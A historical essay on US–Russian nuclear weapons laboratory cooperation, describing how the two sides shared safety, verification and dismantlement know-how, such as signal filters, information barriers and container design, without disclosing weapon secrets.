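The two sides first faced the problem together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The 1974 *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The two governments disagreed about how to check compliance. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, reported that the Soviet Union emphasized seismic methods, which measure vibrations in the ground, while the Reagan administration wanted to put a cable close to the bomb. The State Department estimated that seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could measure a 150-kiloton test as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

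The governments agreed to compare the methods on one explosion at each country's test site. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. A White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988) dates the Nevada explosion to 17 August and the one near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, to September.

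The cable method measures how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock. Engineers drill a second hole near the bomb's and lower a cable into it. *Test ban compliance* puts the distance between the holes at roughly 50 feet. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return. As the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, the pulses travel a shorter distance and return sooner. The return times therefore give the shock wave's position from moment to moment.

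A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave. Lamb gives a simplified formula for its speed:

D = A × [1 + (T ÷ R)^1.5]

D is the speed of the shock wave and R is its distance from the explosion. A depends on the rock and is about 2.8 kilometers per second in granite. T is a distance that grows with the cube root of the yield and is about 20 meters for 150 kilotons in granite. Ten meters from the explosion, the formula gives a speed of about 10.7 kilometers per second for a 150-kiloton test and 8.4 for a test half that size.

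Unfortunately, a long cable beside a nuclear explosion also acts as an antenna and picks up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse. Lamb warned that detailed analysis of this pulse would reveal sensitive information about the bomb's design and performance. The Soviet team shared this worry, but Evgeny Avrorin of VNIITF told Hecker that at first his side had trouble explaining it without disclosing something sensitive. If the Soviet engineers had said which part of the signal worried them and why, they would have shown the Americans where in the signal to look for design information.

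They solved this by working out which data they needed to measure the yield. Avrorin said the high-frequency part of the pulse was of no use for this, so the engineers could filter it out. A filter could remove the fastest changes in the signal and keep the slower ones because the useful data come much later. According to Lamb, the temperature inside the bomb reaches about ten million degrees within roughly a millionth of a second. The useful data on the shock wave come from about half a millisecond to just under three milliseconds after a 150-kiloton explosion. The two sides only had to agree that they didn't need the fast signal, so they never had to discuss what it contained.

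Avrorin was speaking more than twenty years later, but records from the time support the outline of the story. A National Archives file list of papers that American officials gave to the Soviets in 1988 includes a preliminary evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device" and a memorandum on how intrusive the experiment would be. The Americans had the same worry about any Soviet equipment in Nevada. Lamb wrote that the American recording equipment already avoided capturing sensitive information, and that the United States could insist that Soviet equipment do the same.

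The negotiators then made the arrangement permanent in a protocol to the test ban treaty, which took effect in December 1990. It required an "anti-intrusiveness device" in every measuring cable to block any signal unrelated to the yield. The procedure was as follows:

- The country conducting the test supplied the device, but it had to choose a type that both countries had approved.
- The visiting team installed the device while the hosts watched.
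- Both teams could test and monitor it until the final rehearsal, but neither could touch it unless the other was watching.
- When everyone left the area before the explosion, the hosts took sole control of triggering it.

The hosts could therefore be sure that the device would protect their secrets, and the visitors could check beforehand that it would not spoil their measurement. The protocol's wording suggests a switch that cuts the signal at a chosen moment, rather than the filter Avrorin described. Either device would separate the useful part of the signal from the part that could reveal secrets.

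The only information the visitors needed from the electromagnetic pulse was the exact moment of the explosion. The protocol let them get it through a separate approved device on one or two of the cables, and the hosts could monitor and record the same timing signal.

Organizers sometimes avoided the problem by showing visitors a substitute. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* has a photograph from 27 January 1988 of workmen bundling cable for a Soviet delegation, purely as a demonstration and not for a real test. Lamb wrote that an American weapon test used about 50 to 250 diagnostic pipes and cables, depending on its nature, so seeing the real bundle could have given the visitors clues about the experiment.

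Avrorin considered trust the most important result of the 1988 experiment and said that the two sides had learned to work together "at the edge of the classified task area."

### Designing containers from the outside

The 1992 container project posed a similar problem, but with a physical object instead of a signal. Sandia's engineers could not design the container without knowing the size and heat output of the Russian pits, or plutonium cores. Jerry Freedman had called these two facts delicate.

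The pit's heat output was sensitive information because it almost reveals the pit's mass. Weapons-grade plutonium produces roughly two and a half watts per kilogram through radioactive decay, so a physicist who learned that a pit gives off ten watts could infer that it contains about four kilograms. But the engineers could not ignore the heat, because the insulation that protects a container's contents from fire also traps the pit's warmth. If the container's designer underestimates the heat, the contents may slowly overheat.

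The engineers could start from a public standard. Freedman said that the containers had to meet the strict criteria of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, which were compatible with the American regulator's rules. These criteria describe the accident and don't depend on secret details of the cargo. The agency's tests for packages of highly radioactive material include a nine-meter drop onto a surface that does not give way and thirty minutes in a fire at 800°C. Engineers can run these tests with a dummy load of the right weight, so both countries can study the results without either bringing a pit.

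Freedman recalled that Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF then quickly grasped the requirements for design, manufacture and testing, identified the issues the two sides had to settle, and dismissed the others after considering the facts. When Ilkaev's delegation visited Sandia in December 1992, the goal was already to finalize the design.

Neither Ilkaev nor Freedman gave Hecker the final figures for size and heat. An engineer would normally ask for upper limits instead of exact values. If the Russians had said, to use invented numbers, that no pit would be wider than 30 centimeters or give off more than 20 watts, the Americans could have designed a safe container and learned only that the real pits were below those limits. Higher limits reveal less, but they also make the container bulkier and harder to cool. Ilkaev and Freedman may well have agreed on limits, though neither said so.

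Ilkaev described the topic of the Sandia meeting as "completely unclassified," while Freedman stressed the delicate issues. These descriptions can both be accurate, since the container was ordinary engineering and only its contents were sensitive. Ilkaev's expertise as a weapons specialist also helped, because he could tell which American questions were necessary for safety and which were merely interesting.

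The laboratories later used the same approach in AMIS and TOBOS, two projects to monitor the condition of a warhead from its container.

### Concepts without details

When Arkady Brish lectured at Sandia, Mikhailov had instructed him to keep to broad approaches. Brish remembered a large hall and an attentive audience that asked questions. He tried to explain his view of nuclear weapons as a factor for peace, which was a safe topic. Taking questions was riskier, because a speaker can clear a script with the security office in advance but has to decide on the spot whether an answer goes into too much detail.

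Take the weaklink, the part that fails early in a fire so that the warhead can't detonate. An engineer could talk about it at three levels:

| Level | What the engineer might say | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A part that the weapon needs should fail before the barriers around the firing circuits do | A general idea that any designer can use |
| Method | Here is how to test whether parts fail in the right order in different fires | How to check one's own design |
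| Detail | This part, in this warhead, fails at this temperature | Something about a real weapon, and perhaps how to defeat its protection |

The principle and the method were the most useful to the other side anyway. Russian engineers could not have used the failure temperature of an American part in their own warheads, because the rest of the design was different. They needed the reasoning behind it to work out a temperature of their own.

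A common vocabulary, such as the glossary that the two sides proposed at Ekaterinburg, could make it easier to stay at this level. Russian uses the same word for safety and security, so an American who asked about safety devices, meaning protection against fire, could seem to be asking about locks. The Russian might then refuse to answer a harmless question or, worse, describe locks that the American had not asked about. People also tend to clear up misunderstandings by giving examples, and weapons engineers know weapons best. Agreed definitions would reduce the need for such examples.

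Engineers could not discuss every subject in such general terms. After 2000 the laboratories did more work on transparency, which meant showing the other side that a warhead had been dismantled. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF said it was difficult to keep this work conceptual because "you have to get specific." An engineer can explain in general terms how to keep a weapon safe in a fire, but an inspector cannot confirm that the object in a box is a warhead without learning something about that object.

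### Negative guidance

An engineer using negative guidance reacts to the other side's ideas but explains nothing. The other side describes an approach, and the engineer privately compares it with what he or she knows, then says, for instance, that it will not work. The other side revises the idea and tries again, making progress without hearing a description of the engineer's own design.

Paul White of Los Alamos said the Americans used negative guidance with the Russians on features close to those of advanced permissive action links (PALs), according to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies why states share safety technology with rivals. These coded locks were hard to discuss using the other techniques. Designers build the more advanced ones deep into the warhead so that a thief cannot simply bypass them, and an engineer could hardly describe one in full without describing part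 of the weapon around it. But Russian engineers could describe their own ideas, and the Americans could warn them of flaws.

American officials had used the method before with France, an ally. In a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that the United States had secretly been helping the French nuclear weapons program since the early 1970s. French specialists described what they were planning, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. This got around American legal restrictions on transferring information about weapon design.

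Negative guidance can help improve a weapon's performance as well as its safety. The Americans used it to help France build better weapons, but US policy prohibited giving Russia such help. A specialist can say "that won't work" about a lock or about a design for a more powerful warhead, so with the Russians, the rules and the participants had to keep the discussion to safety and security.

Even a reaction probably discloses something. When an expert rejects an idea, the listener learns that the expert has a reason. If the expert usually objects to bad ideas, silence amounts to approval. The rules of the 1990s allowed the two sides to exchange only unclassified information, so an American could safely object on general engineering grounds, for example that a certain kind of switch tends to stick in the cold. An objection based on knowledge of a secret American lock would have revealed a little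 of the secret, even without describing the lock. The two objections could sound the same to a listener.

The method had a built-in safeguard because the people asking for help had to reveal their ideas first. French engineers were revealing theirs to a friendly country, but Russian engineers were dealing with a country that might one day want to defeat the lock, so they had good reason to keep their questions few and general.

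### Turning a secret measurement into yes or no

Inspectors who want to confirm that a container holds part of a nuclear weapon cannot rely on the owner's description. They need a measurement, but a good measurement of a warhead reveals secret information about its design. Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* describes several early attempts to deal with this problem.

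In a trial that began in 1967, the United States had inspectors watch its own workers dismantle 40 real warheads and handle 32 fake ones. The inspectors had almost unrestricted visual access, and nobody tried to hide classified information. The official report concluded that such inspections would reveal secrets, but that redesigned facilities and equipment could protect them.

Inspectors under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one. They used a deliberately crude measurement, in which a detector outside the missile's canister recorded the pattern of neutrons from the warheads. The patterns for one and three warheads differed, and according to Hafemeister the measurement revealed no critical design information.

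A more precise instrument reveals much more. On 5 July 1989 Soviet and American scientists pointed a high-quality gamma-ray detector at a warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* for 24 minutes. Each radioactive isotope, or variety of an element, gives off gamma rays at its own characteristic energies, so the record of energies, called a spectrum, can be used to identify the isotopes present. This spectrum showed plutonium-239 and uranium-235, as expected, but also uranium-232, which meant that the uranium had been inside a nuclear reactor before it was enriched. The scientists had set out to test whether they could detect a warhead, but they also learned something about how the Soviet Union produced its uranium.

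An information barrier lets inspectors use a precise instrument without seeing what it records. The simplest kind checks an attribute, a property that the two sides have agreed in advance a genuine item should have. Suppose that the attribute is weapons-grade plutonium. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, and weapon designers prefer it with little plutonium-240. The two sides might agree that it counts as weapons-grade if there is less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, a ratio of 0.1. The check would then go like this:

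1. The owner places the closed container in front of a detector inside a shielded cabinet.
2. The detector records the gamma-ray spectrum.
3. A computer in the cabinet calculates the ratio of the two isotopes from the spectrum. Say that it is 0.06.
4. The computer compares 0.06 with 0.1 and turns on a green light.
5. The computer erases the spectrum and the ratio.

The inspector sees a green light, which means the ratio is below 0.1, but does not learn that it was 0.06. Another kind of barrier compares the spectrum with a template, a stored recording of an item both sides accept as genuine. Templates are harder to fool, but someone has to keep the secret recording safe between inspections.

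The barriers were necessary partly because the two countries kept different secrets. Russia kept the exact isotopic composition of its weapons plutonium secret, while the United States had made its own public. An American official could therefore have shown a Russian inspector an isotopic ratio that a Russian official could not have shown in return. The United States kept secret how much plutonium was in a particular warhead component. With a barrier, each country could answer the same question about its own plutonium, whatever its secrecy laws.

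Hafemeister notes that attribute checks, templates and information barriers were developed too late for the Cold War arms control treaties, which is one reason those treaties limited missiles and launchers instead of warheads. In *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo cover the development of a barrier in their history of the Trilateral Initiative, a US–Russian–IAEA project that ran from 1996 to 2002. Many IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, so neither the United States nor Russia could show them raw data without risking a breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

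At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation a system that checked six attributes of a plutonium component from an American weapon, including its isotopic ratio and mass. The visitors saw only whether the component had passed. Russian institutes did related work under WSSX. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA told Hecker that his institute had tested devices for identifying nuclear materials and techniques for verifying a warhead's identity.

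### How much ten answers give away

A single yes-or-no answer discloses very little, at most one bit of information, which is enough to cut the possibilities in half. The danger comes from asking repeatedly with a different threshold each time.

Suppose an inspector knows only that a component contains between 0 and 10.24 kilograms of plutonium, and that the true figure, which the owner wants to hide, is 3.715 kilograms. The machine answers only whether the mass is above a threshold, but the inspector may choose the threshold. The best strategy is to pick the middle of the remaining range every time:

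| Question | Threshold (kg) | Above it? | Remaining range (kg) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 | No | 0 to 5.12 | 5.12 kg |
| 2 | 2.56 | Yes | 2.56 to 5.12 | 2.56 kg |
| 3 | 3.84 | No | 2.56 to 3.84 | 1.28 kg |
| 4 | 3.20 | Yes | 3.20 to 3.84 | 640 g |
| 5 | 3.52 | Yes | 3.52 to 3.84 | 320 g |
| 6 | 3.68 | Yes | 3.68 to 3.84 | 160 g |
| 7 | 3.76 | No | 3.68 to 3.76 | 80 g |
| 8 | 3.72 | No | 3.68 to 3.72 | 40 g |
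| 9 | 3.70 | Yes | 3.70 to 3.72 | 20 g |
| 10 | 3.71 | Yes | 3.71 to 3.72 | 10 g |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers divide it by 2^10, or 1,024. The inspector now knows the mass to within 10 grams, although the machine never displayed a number. Ten more answers would narrow the range to about a hundredth of a gram, if the instrument were that precise.

The two sides can prevent this by fixing the threshold before the first measurement. If the threshold is always 2 kilograms, the inspector learns that this component contains more than 2 kilograms and cannot learn more by asking again. Six attributes with one fixed threshold each give at most six bits of information. In practice they give less, because the inspector usually expects the item to be genuine. If the inspector is already 99 percent sure of a yes, the answer provides about 0.08 bits on average.

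A fixed threshold isn't quite enough, though, because instruments make small random errors. Suppose the threshold is 2 kilograms, the typical error is 50 grams, and the inspector may measure the same component a hundred times. If it passes 84 times, its mass is probably about 2.05 kilograms, since a component exactly at the threshold would pass half the time and a much heavier one would always pass. The two sides therefore have to limit the number of measurements or set the threshold far below the mass of any genuine item. They also have to fix the distance between the container and the detector, because if the result depends on the strength of the radiation, an inspector could change the effective threshold by moving the detector.

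The same arithmetic applies to negative guidance. A designer choosing among 1,024 combinations of features could in principle find the right one from an expert's yes-or-no reactions to ten well-chosen questions. This would be harder in practice, because human experts are less consistent than machines and can refuse to continue when they notice a pattern in the questions. But counting bits can also understate the damage, because one "no" can save a design team years of work on an idea that would have failed, while the last digit of a mass may help a rival very little.

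### Trust in people and trust in equipment

Lectures and negative guidance depend almost entirely on people. Mikhailov could tell Brish not to go into details, but no instrument could have stopped Brish from doing so. Filters and information barriers depend more on equipment, which the two sides can test before they use it. The containers are in between, because anyone could check the results of a fire test, but only the Russians knew whether the figures for their pits were right.

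| Technique | Mainly depends on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a signal | Equipment | The filter lets a secret through, or blocks data that the visitors need |
| Working from the outside | People, with public tests as a check | The owner gives wrong figures, or the designer asks for more than the job requires |
| Concepts without details | People | The speaker goes too far in answering a question |
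| Negative guidance | People | Reactions add up to a description |
| Information barrier | Equipment | The machine leaks data, or shows a green light for a fake |

Equipment reduces the need to trust the other side, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the equipment. Even close allies found this difficult. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise that the United States and Britain ran in 2010 and 2011, in which one team played the hosts, a country dismantling its weapons, and another played the monitors. The monitors expected to authenticate the equipment, meaning to confirm that it was genuine and worked properly, without having to justify their methods. The hosts expected an equal say, because a mistake by the monitors could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The monitors found the hosts' requests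 for explanations intrusive and controlling. When the monitors brushed off these requests, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors were sincere about cooperating.

The disagreement over an information barrier has a technical cause. The monitors want to take the machine apart after the measurement to check that nobody rigged it to show a green light. The hosts cannot allow this, because traces of the secret data might still be inside. One solution is for the two sides to build several identical machines and let the monitors choose at random which one will measure the warhead component. The monitors can then take home one of the others, which has never been near a secret object, and dismantle it completely.

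## What was exchanged?

The exchanges ranged from bulletproof blankets to advice on taking old warheads apart. The least sensitive exchanges came first. Russia accepted the blankets in the early 1990s, years before the dismantlement workshop of 2000. Most of the early help went from the United States to Russia, but information flowed both ways once the engineers moved on to accidents, monitoring and dismantlement.

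### Blankets, railcars and fences

Between fiscal years 1992 and 1997, Congress authorized over $1.8 billion for the Pentagon's Nunn-Lugar program in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the General Accounting Office report *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997).

A former member of the Pentagon's team wrote for the Stimson Center that armored blankets were the first help the Russians agreed to take. The Russians laid them over warheads returning by train from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The blankets made a good first project because the manufacturer needed to know only roughly how big the load was and which bullets to stop, neither of which reveals much about a warhead. According to CISAC, the modified railcars also let the Russians monitor shipments securely. German Smirnov of VNIIA told Hecker that the deliveries, which included tools and instruments for emergency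 teams, helped Russia destroy surplus weapons faster.

The United States could audit each project up to three times a year, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). In mid-1994 the Pentagon planned an audit of the blankets as a model for later audits. Audits could have been more intrusive than supplying the blankets, since an auditor who wanted to see a blanket in use would have to go near a warhead.

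In April 1995 the two countries signed agreements on the security of warhead storage and transport. The Pentagon could now deal directly with the 12th Main Directorate (12th GUMO), the part of the Russian Ministry of Defense that looks after warheads. The Pentagon bought the directorate 50 kilometers of triple-layered fencing with microwave sensors and alarms that detect tampering. The directorate did not yet want to tell the Americans about its storage sites, so it transported and installed the fencing itself.

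### A computer system for counting warheads

The directorate kept its inventory on paper, according to the Stimson Center account. Each warhead had a "passport" that recorded every repair and everyone who handled it, and the storage sites faxed their reports to headquarters. The directorate estimated that a full audit would take two to three weeks.

The Americans offered to computerize the inventory. In Moscow in 1995, they demonstrated a system with a dummy database they had built from unclassified historical information about Russian sites. The Russians could watch it track an imaginary warhead from one site to another without revealing anything about a real one.

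The Russians worried that the software, made by the American company Oracle, might contain a backdoor. The Pentagon therefore paid for Russian specialists to fly to California and read the code in a clean room at Oracle's headquarters, where they could not bring electronics, paper or pens. The Russian Ministry of Defense also x-rayed the hardware, and the Americans supplied shielding for the server rooms to stop anyone outside from picking up the computers' signals. American export law barred the Americans from sharing classified shielding standards, so they bought the best commercial material they could find.

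The Pentagon worried that the system might help Russia manage its deployed weapons, so at first it limited the system to warheads awaiting dismantlement. After Russian assurances, it extended the system to all the warheads in the directorate's storage. The Russians entered the real data themselves and kept the Americans out of the Moscow command center once construction ended. The Americans equipped 42 sites in three phases, at a cost of about $115 million. The directorate said that a full audit now took a couple of hours. The two sides discussed the design of such systems for years without exchanging serial numbers or dismantlement schedules.

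### Protecting nuclear material

Plutonium is harder to keep track of than warheads because a plant that handles it as powder, liquid and scrap has to measure it rather than count it. If a plant processes 1,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate to 0.6 percent, its books could appear to balance even if someone had stolen six kilograms, about enough for a bomb. The projects on "material protection, control and accounting", many of which began as lab-to-lab work, therefore combined better measurement with fences and alarms.

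American-funded upgrades at dozens of Russian sites included modern perimeter fences, surveillance cameras and equipment for tracking material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011) reports that US spending on this work rose from about $41 million in 1995 to $99 million in 1996.

Money and methods went mainly to Russia, but the Russian institutes contributed their own expertise. VNIIA had experience with radiation monitors and in 1992 offered to lead Minatom's work on the hardware. In April 1993 its director, Yuri Barmakov, joined 25 Russian specialists on a tour of American sites to study how they protected and accounted for material. Barmakov told Hecker that he had seen mid-1980s computers in a laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and asked why nobody had replaced them. The answer was that they worked well enough.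 Good accounting evidently did not require the most advanced technology, which made it easier to share.

The methods were not very sensitive, so an American could teach anyone how to measure plutonium in a can. But a Russian law of July 1993 made the design and security arrangements of nuclear weapons facilities a state secret, which put details such as the layout of the alarms around a Russian weapons plant off limits.

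### Physics with explosives

Basic science is harder to rank by sensitivity because the laboratories could publish their results even though the equipment often came out of weapons work. One example is the pulsed power equipment used in the 1993 experiment at Sarov, which stores energy and releases it in a very short burst.

In one common type of explosive-driven generator, an electric current creates a magnetic field inside a metal tube, and an explosive then crushes the tube. The strength of the field (B) multiplied by the area inside the tube (A) stays nearly constant while this happens:

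B before × A before ≈ B after × A after

If the tube shrinks to a tenth of its original width, its cross-sectional area falls to a hundredth and the field becomes about 100 times stronger. Physicists use such fields to study how matter behaves under extreme conditions.

Each side brought equipment to the Sarov experiment, and both got the data. The labs went on to work together on many other subjects. Evgeny Avrorin told Hecker that a list of VNIITF's lab-to-lab contracts filled more than 14 pages and that the work extended to astrophysics. For its 1998 letter on nuclear cooperation, the General Accounting Office reviewed summaries of all 289 of Livermore's contracts with Russia and another 228 from Los Alamos and Sandia. The contracts covered every kind of joint work. By comparison, WSSX produced only a little over 100 projects in total, by CISAC's count.

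### The three working groups

The three WSSX working groups dealt with dismantlement, protection by external means, and sensitive information and emergency response. John Kane of Sandia and Smirnov co-chaired the group on external protection.

Vladimir Afanasiev, a warhead safety specialist at VNIIEF, gives examples of what protection by external means could involve in *Summary of RFNC-VNIIEF Joint Nuclear Safety Projects*, which covers several agreements without sorting projects by program. VNIIEF developed seals that show whether someone has opened a container, including padlock seals that a radio system can identify. It also made a protective sheet that withstands bullets, drills, cutting torches and chemicals, even in combination, for use on vehicles, storage buildings and safes. The institute took out 12 Russian patents on the seals alone. Patents are public, so the Russians evidently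 did not consider the basic designs very sensitive.

Counting the projects is difficult because the participants disagree about which ones belonged to WSSX. Barmakov told Hecker that VNIIA's 54 proposals of October 1994 took advantage of the new agreement. VNIIA's Andrey Sviridov said the institute prepared 56 proposals between October 1994 and the middle of 1995, so it may have added two later. He regarded them as lab-to-lab work because they covered materials science and fast physical processes as well as safety components, and because formal discussion of them under WSSX began only after a Russian tour of American laboratories at the end of 1995. The dates support his view. The laboratories signed the first eight contracts, which covered about one proposal in seven, in February 1995, before WSSX was in force.

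The number of workshops also depends on what one counts. White dated the first to November 1995 and counted more than seven others in the agreement's first five years. CISAC refers to "dozens of technical interactions" over the life of WSSX, but that figure includes joint studies and exchanges of papers.

### What came of the clause on publication

The agreement also allowed the two countries to recommend criteria for what anyone should publish about warheads. There is no sign that they ever issued any, and none of the participants in Hecker's roundtable mentions them. Either the two sides never agreed on criteria or they kept them secret. They would have had reason to keep them secret, since a list of facts that nobody should publish would tell a bomb designer what to look for.

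The closest known results to a common standard are two books. According to Afanasiev, the Pentagon paid for a history of Soviet nuclear weapons and a book on the safety of nuclear weapons in Russia. Afanasiev's *Key Russian Leaders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Safety Cooperation* includes a photograph of Viktor Mikhailov exchanging souvenirs with an American after the presentation of the safety book, and another of the two delegations after a workshop on the history of nuclear weapons. The writers must have decided which facts were safe to print, but they could have done this under Russia's own rules. The books therefore show that the two countries cooperated on publishing, but not that they agreed on a common standard.

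VNIIEF also did a study for Sandia on the signs that a third party was developing or testing nuclear weapons. The study served the same purpose as the clause on publication.

### The 1997 workshop on accidents

Emergency response was the more productive half of the work that Livermore and VNIITF led. In June 1997 Roger Ide of Livermore organized a workshop in Sarov on responding to nuclear accidents. Ide led the laboratory's part in the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of American specialists who look for lost or stolen nuclear devices. Livermore's Jeff Richardson told Hecker that the workshop covered four topics:

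- how each country organizes its response, and with what procedures and technology
- how to assess an accident
- how to predict the consequences with models and keep them to a minimum
- how to train people and handle damaged weapons safely

Most of this does not require knowledge of a warhead's design. For example, two countries can model together where the wind will carry plutonium dust after a fire. The contamination at any spot is roughly proportional to the amount released, so they can calculate the result for one gram, and each can then privately multiply it by the amount in its own warhead.

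Handling a damaged weapon is more delicate, because the safest way to move it may depend on what is inside. VNIIEF's partial solution, which Afanasiev describes, is a shelter that a crew can bring to an accident in blocks and assemble into a hemisphere over the damaged warhead. It can contain an explosion equivalent to 100 kilograms of TNT while the crew makes the warhead safe. Its designers needed an upper limit on the size of the explosion, but not the amount of explosive in any particular weapon.

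### Aging explosives, lightning and fire

A warhead contains ordinary high explosive, which can scatter plutonium if it goes off by accident. John Ruminer, who headed weapons engineering at Los Alamos, said in a 2017 interview for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (*John Ruminer Interview*) that aged explosives are more sensitive than new ones. Los Alamos organized WSSX workshops on the safety of explosives, and the two sides also discussed "accident environments", meaning the heat, impacts and other stresses that a weapon might meet in an accident. In these exchanges, they shared papers and experience about how explosives behave in general.

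White also mentioned lightning protection to Hecker, without giving details. A lightning strike can carry tens of thousands of amperes, and some of that current could reach a stored weapon through pipes or cables. Engineers can reduce this danger by connecting the metal in the walls so that the current flows around the room. The subject suited the rules well because this protection depends much more on the building than on the warhead.

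The exchange on wildfires was unplanned. In May 2000 the Cerro Grande fire destroyed more than 400 homes in Los Alamos and threatened buildings that held explosives, plutonium and tritium, according to CISAC. Ruminer had spent two weeks in the emergency center and was due in Sarov in early June for the workshop on dismantlement. The laboratory's director told Ruminer to go anyway and to tell the Russians about the fire.

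The talk filled the hall, and Sarov's fire chief, Anatoli Kravchenko, then asked Ruminer to speak to the city's firefighters, who asked questions for several hours. Ruminer, a weapons engineer, could not answer some of their questions, so Kravchenko wanted to meet the Los Alamos fire chief. Sarov and Los Alamos were sister cities, but the sister-city group had no money for the trip. Ruminer instead proposed the trip to the WSSX steering group, arguing that fire endangered buildings with nuclear material in both countries. White said that the American departments approved it "without a question."

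A team from Los Alamos went to Sarov in March 2001, and ten or eleven Russians made a return visit in 2003. Ruminer's proposal covered firefighters, police, emergency managers and hazardous-materials specialists. The two fire chiefs discussed how to fight a peat fire, and Sarov later had one. Ruminer remembered the Sarov fire as coming soon after the Los Alamos fire, but CISAC dates a peat fire at the edge of the Sarov complex to 2010.

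### AMIS and TOBOS

The Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS) brought the exchanges closer to real warheads. Russian weapons institutes and companies built it to monitor warheads using devices on their containers. It was separate from the Pentagon's inventory system, which recorded what people entered into a computer.

Sandia and VNIIA began planning the experiments in 1998, according to Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, in *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*. They wanted to know whether technology could help guards monitor a warhead store, detect intruders and keep a better count. They needed somewhere to test the equipment, but a real store was full of secrets. VNIIA therefore fitted out a building in southern Moscow as an unclassified imitation of one, which opened in December 1999. A typical demonstration went like this:

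1. A truck brought in a container, and workers unloaded it with an overhead crane.
2. The workers moved it to a reception room, checked it, attached a monitoring device and entered it in the inventory.
3. They put the container in its assigned place in the vault and secured the room.
4. The device reported its status at regular intervals to a control room in the building and to a second one about 15 kilometers away.

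American engineers and Russian officers could watch the whole procedure without going near a warhead. They could also check whether the equipment interfered with ordinary work, which mattered because guards tend to switch off an alarm that makes their job too difficult.

Sandia had meanwhile developed a similar system called T-1. Sandia sent one to VNIIA for testing, and VNIIA sent an AMIS to Sandia. Sviridov told Hecker that these tests proved both systems worked and did much the same job. Each laboratory could let its rival study a security device closely, presumably because the hardware contained no information about warheads and the operators could keep their codes and site layouts secret. Sandia did similar work with VNIIEF. The *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* (1999) covers the T-1, a Russian radio tag, a seal called the Smart Bolt and field tests of remote monitoring.

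The next project, TOBOS, whose Russian name means roughly "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems", brought AMIS to the Russian military. The 12th Main Directorate offered test sites at a Ministry of Defense research center in northern Saint Petersburg, where specialists tried versions of AMIS for storage, trucks and trains. Sandia was still preparing papers on the project in 2004, including the *Safety and security technologies for Russian warheads (TOBOS) draft* (2004). Sviridov believed that AMIS and TOBOS were the only WSSX work in which the laboratories and military agencies of both countries all took an active part. The Russian Ministry of Defense later introduced some of the technologies at its own facilities, which is better evidence of their value than a successful demonstration.

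Sandia and VNIITF also built an instrument that dealt more directly with the warhead's contents. Seager (2007) described it as a way to determine the main attributes of the uranium, plutonium and explosives in a package while protecting sensitive data, which is what an information barrier does.

### The dismantlement workshop of June 2000

Dismantlement was the most sensitive subject. Ruminer told the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that both governments were at first reluctant to let weapons engineers talk about actual warhead safety. Scientists from the two countries could already meet at conferences and read each other's papers, but the engineers had had almost no contact.

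Approval for a workshop came in about 1997 or 1998. Ruminer and Afanasiev, who had never met, began planning it by telephone through an interpreter. They set a date in early 1999 but had to postpone it, one of about three postponements. They settled the topics in advance, exchanged translated papers and had classification officers review the American talks. Ruminer's delegation included engineers from the three laboratories, the Pantex warhead assembly plant in Texas and the Nevada Test Site.

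The first day in Sarov was stiff. Speakers read their papers and sat down, and the Americans didn't know who the speakers were. The next day, at Ruminer's suggestion, speakers began explaining what they did in the weapons program, and the discussion became more relaxed. By the end of the week, the engineers from Sarov and Snezhinsk were accusing each other of not telling the Americans the whole truth.

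Both sides agreed that taking a weapon apart is more dangerous than putting it together. A new warhead has clean parts of known dimensions, but in an old one materials have reacted with each other, metal has corroded and some parts have stuck together. Ruminer got the impression that corrosion was a bigger problem for the Russians, although none of them had said so directly.

A Russian engineer remarked in an unclassified talk that nuclear weapons stink when taken apart, and the Americans nodded knowingly. CISAC tells this as a story about what the two groups had in common. But Ruminer also noticed that the smell was of rotten eggs, a clue to the gases the materials had produced. An expert could therefore learn something about the chemistry of Russian warheads from a harmless remark.

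The two sides shared information about their procedures more evenly than about their mistakes. The Americans described a fire in an assembly bay and a weapon that workers had dropped, and explained what they had changed afterwards. The Russians said only that they had never had an accident during dismantlement. Ruminer took this to mean that no explosive had ever detonated, and would have liked to hear about the smaller incidents.

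They were more open about their workers. Russian doctors checked each worker's physical and mental condition before every shift. The Americans relied on workers to report colleagues who seemed unfit. The Russians doubted that anyone ever did, but Ruminer had statistics showing that workers did. The Russians had been thinking about worker reliability since at least July 1993, when one of them asked White what to do when people could no longer be trusted to obey the rules.

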